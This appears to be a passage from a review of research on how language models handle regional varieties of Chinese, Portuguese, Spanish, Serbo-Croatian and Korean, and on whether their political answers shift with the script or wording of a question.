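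By late 2026 the strongest models could read Taiwan and mainland Chinese nearly equally well. For *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had local annotators write 2,607 multiple-choice questions about idioms, slang and polite phrases from five Chinese-speaking places. Each place has its own questions, so human scores are needed to judge how hard each set is.

| Place | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
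|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 61.5% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% | 42.7% | 79.5% |

The two best models come close to human accuracy on both Taiwanese and mainland expressions. Some weaker models don't, including Baichuan-M2, which scored 74.6% on the mainland questions and 31.2% on Taiwan's. Average accuracy is lowest on Singapore's questions, although Singapore uses the same script as the mainland.

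A model that scores near 80% on Taiwanese idioms has learned a good deal of Taiwan's vocabulary. If it still writes a mainland word for a user in Taipei, it has probably learned both words and assigns the mainland one a higher probability. This inference combines results from different models and word lists, because Zheng and colleagues tested only comprehension, but it fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o identified objects equally well in both scripts.

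Developers may not notice the problem. According to *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), most tests used for models deployed in Taiwan are translated from English or taken from simplified-character collections. The benchmark's own questions test knowledge of Taiwan, such as its legal system and medical licensing, and a model can answer them correctly in mainland vocabulary.

### Portuguese, where size differs without a comparable conflict

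The larger community of Chinese speakers is also a party to a political dispute, so the effect of its size is hard to separate from the effect of politics. Portuguese helps because no comparable conflict divides its two main standards. Tang and colleagues put Brazilian Portuguese at about 200 million speakers and European Portuguese at 10 million. The two standards differ in vocabulary (a bus is an *ônibus* in Brazil and an *autocarro* in Portugal), spelling, pronoun placement, and forms of address.

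*P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models with 74 short conversations written by two specialists in Portuguese varieties. The user's messages don't explicitly mention either country or variety, but they invite answers in which the two varieties differ. In one, the user says their car is at the repair shop and asks what transport to take, so the model will probably need a word for "bus".

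Each model went through the conversations three times. The first time, it received no instruction about which variety of Portuguese to use. The other two times, the first message included an instruction to answer in Brazilian or in European Portuguese. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, then rated every reply, and the researchers scaled the ratings so that 0 is fully Brazilian and 100 is fully European. The score does not measure the quality of the answer.

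| Model | No instruction | Told to write Brazilian | Told to write European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 (built for Brazil) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Gervásio-70B (Llama adapted for Portugal) | 22.8 | 10.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA-9B (built for Portugal) | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

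Without an instruction, eighteen of the twenty models scored below 50, and fourteen scored below 25. Only AMALIA, whose developers used European Portuguese in both pretraining and post-training, had a strong European default. Gervásio's developers only adjusted Meta's existing Llama models, which had much less effect. The smaller Gervásio scored 12.7, almost the same as the comparable Llama model, which scored 12.6.

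A score near 50 doesn't mean a model writes neutral Portuguese. Gemma-4-31B could have answered half the questions in each variety, or mixed the two within its replies, and the average would be the same. A reader in Lisbon would experience these differently. A score of 50 is also not obviously the right target when one variety has twenty times as many speakers as the other.

Some newer models are more balanced than their predecessors, but not all are. Qwen3-8B scored 10.4, while the newer, similarly sized Qwen3.5-9B scored 35.1. But the small Gemma-4-E4B, at 21.9, was no more European than the older Gemma-3-12B, at 23.4.

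Gemini-3-Flash rated its own replies, which would normally make its scores suspect. Ferreira and colleagues checked its ratings against those of two linguists on 200 replies. Its agreement with the linguists was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the linguists' agreement with each other was 0.69. The researchers also repeated the ratings with Gemma-4-31B, which gave Gemini-3-Flash 61.2 instead of 63.7. The AMALIA project funded the study, so AMALIA's result needs the same scrutiny. Gemma-4-31B gave AMALIA 87.5 and a separate classifier gave it 85.6, so its European default doesn't depend on which rater is used.

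Most models default to Brazilian Portuguese, although nobody has a political reason to make them do so. A mainland word in an answer to a Taiwanese user is therefore weak evidence of a political motive, because the mainland standard's wider use could also explain it. The word can annoy the user just as much whatever its cause.

### Asking for a variety, and keeping it

Models with similar defaults can differ in how well they switch to another standard when asked. Sabiá-4, which a Brazilian company offers for Brazilian users, scored 8.1 by default and 87.2 when told to write European Portuguese. Qwen3-8B had a similar default but reached only 32.7 when told to switch, so a Portuguese user would have got mostly Brazilian text even after asking for European Portuguese.

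The difference between a model's scores under the two instructions roughly measures how well users can control which standard it writes. It was 95.7 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 90.7 for Gemma-4-31B. Llama-3.3-70B and AMALIA both had a difference of 61.1, but for opposite reasons. Llama had difficulty writing European Portuguese, while AMALIA kept many European features when told to write Brazilian. Building AMALIA for European Portuguese, the smaller standard, gave it the right default for users in Portugal but made it somewhat less flexible.

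The European instruction also wore off in some models. Ferreira and colleagues gave it only in the first message and followed the scores over three turns. Most models whose first replies were strongly European stayed that way, while those that started out less European moved back towards Brazilian. Models given the Brazilian instruction showed no similar shift. Linguists who read a sample found that weaker models slipped into Brazilian word order and words such as *ônibus* ("bus") and *geladeira* ("fridge"). These models often combined Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary.

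English shows a similar pattern. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that asking for British English reduces models' American default but doesn't always remove it. In both languages, only users who want the smaller standard have to ask for it, which is easy with the best 2026 models but may take more than one request with weaker ones. Norway's pupils similarly had to seek out software in Nynorsk, while Bokmål software came with the computer.

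### Spanish: does more text mean better knowledge?

A simple explanation for these results would be that models handle a variety better when there is more text in it. *Digital Linguistic Bias in Spanish* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested this idea with a database of 934 concepts and the words for them in 21 Spanish-speaking countries. A car, for example, is a *coche* in Spain and mostly a *carro* in much of Latin America. Kawasaki gave three OpenAI models the name of a country and a list of possible words for a concept, and asked them to pick those that people there would typically use.

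The score compares the model's selection with the words in the database. Its starting point is the Jaccard coefficient *J*, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. Large sets overlap by luck, so Kawasaki subtracts the overlap that random picking would produce:

*J*adj = (*J* − E[*J*]) / (1 − E[*J*]), where E[*J*] ≈ *st* / (*N*(*s* + *t*) − *st*)

Here *N* is the number of words on offer, *s* the number the database lists for the country and *t* the number the model picked. For example, the database has six words for "car" and lists only *coche* for Spain. If a model picked *coche* and *carro*, *J* would be 1/2 and the chance value 2/16, for an adjusted score of 0.43. A perfect answer scores 1 and a random one about 0.

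GPT-5.1 did best overall, with 0.338. It scored 0.508 for Spain, 0.448 for Argentina and 0.381 for Mexico, but only 0.141 for Chile. The estimated amount of online text from each country did not explain these differences, since the correlation was slightly negative (−0.305) and not statistically significant. Chile has one of the largest amounts of text and came last, while Equatorial Guinea has the least of the 21 countries and came third, probably because its vocabulary resembles Spain's.

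The database lists *carro* and *coche* as the Chilean words for "car", so the model got no credit for picking *auto*, *automóvil* and *máquina*, even though *auto* is the ordinary word in Chile. If the database has other entries like this one, part of Chile's low score reflects errors in the reference data. Kawasaki also suspects a mismatch between dialectologists' descriptions and the language of the web.

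The finding also conflicts with an earlier result from Mayor-Rocher and colleagues, who found an almost perfect correlation between text volume and accuracy. They used only 30 items and compared broad dialect areas. Kawasaki's sample of words is much larger, but 21 countries are few for a correlation, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much text from each country the models learned from. Kawasaki's study does show that volume alone does not explain accuracy. Models can do well on a small variety if it resembles a large one, which would help European Portuguese less than it helps the Spanish of Equatorial Guinea.

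These questions don't measure a model's default, because each one named a country. A model could correctly give the Buenos Aires word for a car when asked and still write *coche* for an Argentine who hadn't mentioned where they live.

### Serbian and Croatian: no test of the default

There appears to be no published test of which standard a model writes when a user asks a question in Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian or Montenegrin without naming the standard. This gap is surprising given how much the four names have mattered since 1991.

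Part of the reason is that software has trouble telling the standards apart. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) describes a tool that identifies the language of web pages. Its developers checked 402 sentences that software had labelled Bosnian and found 114 mistakes, compared with 13 in 402 sentences labelled Croatian. Most of the mislabelled sentences were Serbian. One sentence was correct in both Croatian and Serbian, so it could not be assigned to only one of them.

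*HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports a similar problem in building a large multilingual text collection. The software had no category for Serbian in Latin script, so it filed most such pages under Bosnian and some under Croatian. The paper evaluates its models with MultiBLIMP, a set of grammar tests that doesn't separate Bosnian from Croatian and doesn't cover Chinese, Korean, Norwegian or Cyrillic Serbian.

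Other researchers avoid the difficulty by merging the standards. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) treats Serbo-Croatian as a single language, with a prompt that means "This is a sentence in the Serbo-Croatian language". Linguists who regard the four standards as one pluricentric language would find this reasonable. But none of the four governments accepts the name "Serbo-Croatian", and a test built this way can't show whose norms an answer follows.

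The closest evidence for Croatian comes from a proofreading test. Matijević (2025), in *Kakav je lektor ChatGPT?* ("What kind of proofreader is ChatGPT?"), gave GPT-4o a hundred faulty sentences. It corrected 77 in a free account and 74 in a paid one. It dealt well with *č* and *ć*, which many people confuse, but never moved a misplaced unstressed word, such as a short pronoun, to its proper position. It also left the polite *vi* ("you") in lower case in correspondence, where the Croatian norm requires a capital. It changed its answer about a rule for abbreviations when Matijević asked follow-up questions. The test shows that GPT-4o has an imperfect command of standard Croatian, but Matijević did not check whether its errors moved the text towards Serbian.

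Script is the only layer with a documented default, and that default comes from a translation service. Google's translation interface returns Serbian in Cyrillic unless the developer requests otherwise, according to *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026). Cyrillic is the official script under Serbia's constitution, but many Serbs write in Latin script every day.

A proper test following the Portuguese pattern would not be hard to design. A request for a bread recipe would separate Croatian *kruh* from Serbian *hleb*, and both from *hljeb*, the usual form in Montenegro and a common one in Bosnia. A request for a timetable would elicit month names, such as January, which is *siječanj* in Croatian and *januar* in Serbian. Raters would have to accept that some answers fit several standards.

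### Register, and what models make of dialect

Regional differences in Chinese shrink in formal writing. Zheng and colleagues measured this by calculating the distance between a model's internal representations of sets of sentences. Informal Hong Kong expressions were 1.215 from those of the other four places. Converting them to simplified characters reduced the distance to 0.75, and also rewriting them in formal Chinese reduced it to 0.11. The starting distance is unusually large because much of the informal Hong Kong material is Cantonese, but register still made more difference than script.

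Platzgummer and colleagues expect quality to drop steeply when models work in varieties without a standard. Experiments on German show that models also judge the people who write in dialect.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) presented ten models with two imaginary writers, one using standard German and the other a dialect. Half of the experiments only named the dialect in the prompt, for instance "writes in Bavarian German dialect". The other half showed the models a passage from a dialect Wikipedia next to the same passage in standard German. The seven dialects include Low German and two kinds of Frisian, although Germany officially recognises these as languages.

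One task was to assign adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to the two writers. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the adjectives show no pattern and 1 means every adjective matches the stereotype. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 for associating dialect with a lack of education when the prompt named the dialect, and 1.0 when it showed the text. In German surveys, people consider dialect speakers less educated but also friendlier. In this task, most of the significant results for friendliness linked the dialect writer with being unfriendly.

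In the second task, which was closer to a real decision, the models wrote short profiles of the two people and recommended, for example, which of them should apply to work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. A choice scored 1 if it fit the stereotype and −1 if it went against it. GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 on education when it saw only the text, so it followed the stereotype in about 19 out of 20 cases. Only three of the 120 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt showed no significant bias.

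To test whether the models simply treated dialect as bad spelling, Bui and colleagues added random errors to the standard passages and repeated the adjective task. Real dialect produced a stronger bias than the garbled text for every trait except friendliness. Larger models were also more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the decision task with dialect passages, the larger model showed more bias in all 22 significant comparisons. The newer and larger models that write European Portuguese most reliably on request may therefore also show stronger stereotypes about dialect, though no one has tested both on the same models.

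Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing it, and in the decision task this held for 88% of the significant differences. This is awkward for users because naming a variety is also the most direct way to get a model to write it. The experiments tested judgements about other people, such as job applicants, and not replies to a user who speaks dialect. They therefore apply directly to an employer who uses a model to sort applications, and an applicant might do better not to mention speaking Bavarian.

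## Do political answers change with the script or standard of the question?

If a model writes 總統 ("president") for one user and 地区领导人 ("leader of the region") for another, it may be reacting to how each of them writes, but they may also have asked different questions. Asking the model the same question in both scripts rules out the second explanation. For example, "Tell me about Taiwan" is 告诉我关于台湾的事 in simplified characters and 告訴我關於台灣的事 in traditional ones. Four of the nine characters differ, but the words, grammar and meaning are the same.

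Converting a question to another script leaves it the same for a human reader, but the model receives different tokens and may have learned to continue them differently. Translating the question into English would change more, because it replaces every word and models can react to even small changes in wording.

In Chinese, political answers change with the script. The change is very large for statements about Taiwan's status in at least one recent model, but smaller and harder to interpret across wider sets of subjects. Researchers have hardly begun to test this in other languages whose speakers are politically divided.

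A test that converts only the characters isolates the effect of script, but it may understate the difference between the answers people in Shanghai and Taipei actually get, because they also differ in vocabulary.

### Seven Western models on subjects censored in China

China's censors remove some views from the web, and a model trained on what remains may be less likely to express them. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call this censorship bias. They expected more of it in answers to questions written in simplified characters.

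They collected 1,147 sensitive subjects. They took 582 from lists of keywords that trigger censorship on the Chinese internet and 500 names from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, and they chose the other 65 themselves, including Taiwan and Buddhism. As a control, they added 491 random nonpolitical nouns. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to "tell me about" each subject, ten times in each script.

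ChatGPT's answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, differed between simplified and traditional characters. In simplified characters, it described the Uyghurs' language, farming, music and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. In traditional characters, it wrote that the Chinese government was committing genocide and using concentration camps to make Uyghurs give up their culture.

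One pair of answers can't show how common such differences are, so Ahmed and colleagues used four measures. They counted how often each model refused to answer. They used a sentiment model to score the remaining answers as positive, negative or neutral, and added the positive and negative scores to measure how opinionated each answer was. They also trained a classifier, CensorshipDetector, to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that must follow China's censorship rules, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Finally, they measured how strongly each model's answers associated the subjects with 140 positive and negative adjectives. For these comparisons they converted all traditional-character answers to simplified characters, so that the script itself could not affect the measurements.

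In a test, CensorshipDetector labeled 93% of news articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of those from the New York Times's Chinese edition as uncensored.

Ahmed and colleagues found what they counted as evidence of censorship bias in every model and in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and measure. The table sorts these results by direction and by whether the control nouns also showed a significant difference.

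| Model | More refusals in simplified | Less opinion in simplified | More "censored" answers in simplified | Weaker associations in simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes, but nouns too | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o Mini | No, fewer | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No, fewer | Yes, but nouns too | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 | No | No | Yes, but nouns too | No |
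| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No, fewer | Yes | No | Yes, but nouns too |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No, fewer | No | No | Yes, but nouns too |

Only eight cells contain a plain "yes", and three of them belong to GPT-4o.

The refusals fit the hypothesis worst. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, but four of the six they found were in the opposite direction from what one would expect from censorship. The models refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 1,727 of the 1,985 extra refusals. Sexual subjects drew more refusals than any other category, which suggests that many refusals had more to do with explicit-content filters than with politics.

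The classifier labeled almost none of the simplified-character answers from Anthropic's two Claude models as censored, but a substantial share of their traditional-character ones. It seems more likely that the classifier also picks up something besides censorship, such as a style that resembles Baidu Baike's, than that Claude follows Beijing more closely when it writes for Taiwan. If so, the classifier's results for the other models need some caution too.

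Censors have little reason to touch articles about the random nouns in the control set, so a difference between scripts there must come from something else, such as how much text the model saw in each script. Both Claude models associated even these nouns more weakly with adjectives in simplified characters, so their results on that measure provide little evidence about censorship. The gap could still be larger for sensitive subjects, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test this directly. They also did not correct for running many tests at once. A strict correction for 28 tests would remove two of the eight plain results, GPT-4o's on associations and Claude 3.5 Haiku's on opinion.

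Whether the models' opinions are positive or negative is better evidence of a political difference than how much opinion they express. Six of the seven models, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were more positive about pro-government subjects in simplified characters and about dissidents in traditional characters. A general difference in writing quality would not easily produce both results.

The script of the answer also matters. When the researchers asked in English and specified the script of the answer, six of the seven models still gave less opinionated answers in simplified characters than in traditional ones. Asking in English therefore doesn't reliably remove the difference for a user in Taipei who needs the answer in Chinese.

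### Does the developer matter more than the script?

Ahmed and colleagues tested only Western models, because Chinese developers have to build in censorship. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, compared a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, with a Western one, OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

The researchers started from 1,200 Chinese-language news stories and had a model turn each one into a general question without names, places or dates. A story about a factory dismissing 500 workers, for example, could become a question about the social effects of corporate layoffs. Both models answered every question in simplified characters, traditional characters and English. GPT-4o then checked each answer for Chinese state propaganda, looking at features such as slogans, one-sided choice of facts and the treatment of dissent. It labelled an answer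 as propaganda if it found even a weak sign of one feature. It separately checked for negative portrayals of the United States.

| Answers labelled, out of 1,200 | Simplified | Traditional | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, propaganda | 82 | 29 | 1 |
| o3-mini-high, propaganda | 58 | 19 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, anti-US | 60 | 29 | 5 |
| o3-mini-high, anti-US | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The script affected the amount of propaganda more than the developer did. Both the Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and the American model, o3-mini-high, gave roughly three times as many answers labelled as propaganda in simplified characters as in traditional ones. In the same script, DeepSeek-R1 gave only about one and a half times as many as o3-mini-high. As a result, o3-mini-high gave twice as many in simplified characters as DeepSeek-R1 did in traditional ones. Anti-American framing, however, came only from DeepSeek-R1;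 o3-mini-high produced none in any language.

Most answers contained neither. Even for DeepSeek-R1 in simplified characters, fewer than 7% of answers received the propaganda label, although the share reached 23% for questions about international relations. The questions did not name China or any other country, so these figures show how often such content appears unprompted, not how models respond when someone asks about Taiwan.

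This comparison isolates the effect of script less well than the one by Ahmed and colleagues. The researchers had a model translate the questions from traditional into simplified Chinese, which could have changed words as well as characters. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes answered traditional-character questions in simplified characters. GPT-4o was also an awkward choice of judge, because it showed the clearest script effect in the earlier study and might judge the two scripts differently. A human annotator agreed with more than 90% of the labels checked, but the samples were balanced by label, not by script.

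### Statements about Taiwan

A more direct method is to ask a model whether it agrees with a disputed statement. Lin and Fan (2024), in *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models*, did this with eight small models and 20 statements about China and cross-Strait relations. Developers have since replaced all eight models with much stronger ones.

Alibaba's Qwen2 sided with Beijing on 15 statements in simplified characters and 11 in traditional ones. GLM-4, another Chinese model, did so on 12 in simplified and 8 in traditional, and Meta's Llama 3.1 on three in each. Lin and Fan concluded that most models reflect the prevailing stance of the country that developed them, but two of the eight models fit this poorly. Yi, a Chinese model, sided with Beijing on only seven statements in simplified characters, while TAIDE, built in Taiwan, did so on nine. The samples are also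 very small, since each model answered each statement only once per language. GLM-4's two totals therefore differ by just four answers.

By 2026, researchers had good reason to expect Western models' answers to change with the script of the question, but they had little direct evidence on sovereignty. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted that even Western models would give more answers aligned with Beijing when questions were written in simplified Chinese characters, but it tested only traditional ones.

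Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, has since found such an effect in Bolt, a model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. Ko used 22 pairs of statements. Most pairs set a statement that fits Taiwan's constitution and actual government against one that expresses Beijing's position, and software converted the characters without changing a word. The model had to answer yes or no, and Ko read off the probability it assigned to each answer. The score for one pair in one script is

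*d* = *P*(yes to Taiwan's statement) − *P*(yes to Beijing's statement),

with each probability averaged over three ways of putting the question. A score of +1 means that the model always accepts Taiwan's statement and rejects Beijing's, and −1 means the reverse. A model that says yes to everything scores 0, so a general tendency to agree has little effect on the result.

Bolt averaged +0.58 in traditional characters and +0.57 in English, but +0.05 in simplified characters. The average near zero means that in simplified characters Bolt hardly distinguished between the two sides' statements, not that it consistently took Beijing's side. In an extreme case, the probability that it answered yes to "Taiwan is part of the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) was 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.91 in simplified ones.

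Three of the pairs made similar claims about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, and the models' answers to these did not change with the script. This is the best evidence that the effect is about Taiwan. If Bolt were simply worse at processing simplified characters, its answers about New Zealand should have changed too.

By contrast, when Ko named the state as the Republic of China (Taiwan), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still affirmed in both scripts that the state was part of the PRC. A user can't get Taipei's view from that model just by writing in traditional characters.

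Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, decided which statement represents each side. That choice affects whether a model's score is positive or negative, but it can't cause the gap between scripts, because both versions contain the same statements. A more serious limitation is that Ko tested copies of the models compressed heavily enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card, and the full models might answer differently.

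A forced yes or no also doesn't show what a model would write if it could answer freely. When Bolt was asked in Chinese whether it supports Taiwan independence and was free to answer in its own words, it mostly replied only that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. It wrote this in simplified characters even when the question was in traditional ones.

Ko cites a similar recent experiment by Hsiao, in which converting statements to simplified characters moved commercial models towards Beijing's position. Ko also reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed all ten questions of a Taiwan sovereignty benchmark in traditional characters but only one in simplified. According to NVIDIA's documentation for Bolt, the company tested for unwanted bias only with English inputs. Bolt's answers in English look almost the same as those in traditional Chinese, so a developer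 who checks only those two would miss the gap.

### Korean, Serbo-Croatian, Punjabi and Russian

Other divided languages offer opportunities for similar tests that researchers have barely used.

*North or South?* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,765 questions. Of these, 708 were mathematics and science questions written in English, South Korean and North Korean usage. Most models scored slightly lower on the North Korean versions. GPT-5.5 got 55% right in South Korean and 54% in North Korean, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got 59% and 52%. These questions have the same correct answer on both sides of the border, so they test how well a model understands each standard rather than which side it favours politically.

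Another 675 questions do concern topics on which the two societies differ, such as religion, health care and freedom of expression. Here the models had to choose the answer that fits a South Korean or a North Korean context, and they did worse with the North Korean one. But Park and colleagues told the models which context to assume. They also based the correct North Korean answers on the documented experience of ordinary residents, checked by defectors, and usually treated the state's official account as a wrong answer. The results therefore can't show whether models are more likely to give the North Korean state's account when a question uses North Korean spelling. To test that, researchers could ask the models who started the Korean War, using each spelling in turn and without naming a side.

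Serbian would allow an even cleaner comparison than Chinese, because converting Cyrillic to Latin script changes almost nothing but the letters. No published study appears to test whether political answers change between the scripts, or between Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. The sources a model could learn from do differ. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) cites a comparison of Wikipedia articles on Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army massacred Bosniaks in 1995. The Croatian and Bosnian articles called the massacre genocide, while an early Serbian version played it down. The paper also describes criticism of Croatian Wikipedia for minimising the crimes of the Ustasha, Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War. A model that followed each edition would therefore tell each community's readers less about that community's own crimes, rather than favour one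 nation throughout.

Punjabi is written in Gurmukhi in India and in Shahmukhi in Pakistan. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 picture-based reasoning tasks in both scripts and in Latin letters, with the same meaning in each. A political test would need the same design, but nobody seems to have adapted it for questions about the partition of 1947 or about Kashmir.

Russian has a single standard, so script and spelling can't distinguish a Russian speaker in Kyiv from one in Moscow. Ahmed and colleagues mention a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot followed Russian censorship more closely when questioned in Russian than in Ukrainian or English. That study compares languages and treats all Russian speakers alike. A test within Russian could change only the preposition in "in Ukraine" and keep the rest of the question the same. Many Russian speakers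 who want to stress Ukraine's independence write *v Ukraine*, while *na Ukraine* is more common in Russia.

### Whose laws apply when no country is named?

When several states share a language, even a question about parental leave requires a model to choose which state's rules to describe. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They wrote each prompt in both English and Chinese and recorded which country's system the answer described.

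The models' answers often did not focus on a single country. With no further instruction, the four American models described the US system in 29% of their answers to English prompts. Most of their other answers in English compared several countries or stayed general. In Chinese, they described China's system in 43% of answers and almost never compared countries. The three Chinese models described China's system in 62% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 8% of their answers to English prompts.

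In another condition, Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer. The share of English answers based on US rules then rose to 74.5% across all seven models, and 53.3% of Chinese answers used China's rules. So a developer who asks for one answer just to keep responses short can turn a cautious comparison into advice for one country, even without mentioning countries in the instruction.

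The consequences are easy to see in English, which Americans share with Canadians, Britons, Indians and many others. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants having to correct AI tax advice based on US rules. A Canadian's English contains few clues to the writer's country, and a short prompt may contain none.

The Chinese half of the study is less informative about the division between Taiwan and the mainland, because all its prompts were in simplified characters and Taiwan had no separate category. But answers based on any single country other than China or the United States made up about 1% or less of the Chinese answers in every condition. A user in Singapore, where people also use simplified characters, would rarely have got answers based on Singapore's rules without asking for them.

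The vocabulary of some Chinese prompts also pointed to the mainland. Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, but one prompt calls an administrative appeal 行政复议 (*xingzheng fuyi*), the mainland's legal term, rather than 訴願 (*suyuan*), Taiwan's term. It is therefore reasonable to answer such a prompt with the PRC's procedure. Repeating the test in traditional characters, with and without Taiwan's legal terms, would show how much the script and the vocabulary each affect the answers.

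### Party divisions within one standard

American Democrats and Republicans use the same script and spelling, so researchers can't convert a question from one party's standard to the other's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results of a June 2026 test in which the Washington Post asked six chatbots the same political questions and checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both.

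| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. It argued for higher taxes on the wealthy. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

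The developers' declared politics did not reliably predict the answers. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI, produced more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left more often than right. On transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which is also Musk's. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI deliberately adjusted Grok's answers on that topic, though the test can't establish that.

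The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or basic rights, so an answer that omits it is not necessarily biased. That may explain some of the one-sided answers, but probably not those on taxes or single-payer health care, where people who accept the same facts can disagree about what the government should do. According to ETtoday's *ChatGPT、Gemini會影響你的政治判斷？* (2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all replied that they design their models to be balanced or objective. The Post did not study whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

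In May 2026 a company called Forum AI ran another test, putting more than 3,100 questions on the news to four chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left, while Grok's mostly tilted right. The Gemini result is compatible with the Post's test, in which Gemini's few one-sided answers all leaned left, but the Grok result conflicts with it. Grok may lean differently on questions about elections and world events than on questions about policy, so it would be unwise to give it a single position on a left-right scale.

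Models can also lean in opposite directions within the same standard. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) had models play South Korean voters with backgrounds drawn from census data, and compared their votes with certified election results. Without correction for bias, simulated moderates chose progressive candidates 97% of the time. But in the same 2025 race, Alibaba's Qwen3 overstated the progressive side by 11.8 percentage points, while EXAONE, from South Korea's LG, leaned 17.2 points towards the conservatives. Both models worked in Korean, so the prompt language can't explain the difference.

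None of these party tests varies the wording to suit the person asking. The nearest English equivalent of changing the script would be to ask the same question with "estate tax" and then with "death tax", and compare the answers.

Ko did something similar for Taiwan, where the name of the state is a partisan matter. The original statements mostly said "Taiwan", and some called the PRC simply "China". Ko argues that using "China" this way takes a side in Taiwan's domestic debate, because under the constitution Taiwan's own state is the Republic of China. Ko therefore rewrote the statements to say "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and to name the PRC in full. The new wording moved every model's score towards Taiwan's side, by 0.10 to 0.33. In simplified characters, Bolt's score went from indistinguishable from zero to clearly on Taiwan's side, although the gap between the scripts remained. Two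 Taiwanese users who write the same characters can therefore get different answers from a model because they use different names for their country.

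## What do comparisons between languages show about divisions within one?

Most research on language and political answers makes cross-lingual comparisons, for example by asking models the same question in Japanese and in Chinese. The results do not necessarily apply to each group of people who speak one of those languages. 陳 (2026), in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* ("Japanese think tank: three in ten answers lean towards China when people ask AI in Chinese"), told Taiwanese readers about a test in which models' answers favoured Beijing twice as often in Chinese as in Japanese. The article presented this as a concern for Taiwan, where most people also use Chinese to question AI. But the figure was for Chinese as a whole, so it applies to a user in Taipei only if the cause of the difference affects every kind of Chinese alike.

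### One questionnaire, many languages

A common instrument is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as that economic globalisation should serve humanity rather than transnational corporations. Respondents choose one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers give them a score from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

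Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the test to seven freely downloadable models in 14 languages. They used the questionnaire's own translations and varied only the request around each statement, using eleven wordings such as "What is your view on the following proposition". This gave each model eleven scores per axis in each language. They then used a statistical test to compare the two sets of scores for each of the 91 pairs of languages. In the table, the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

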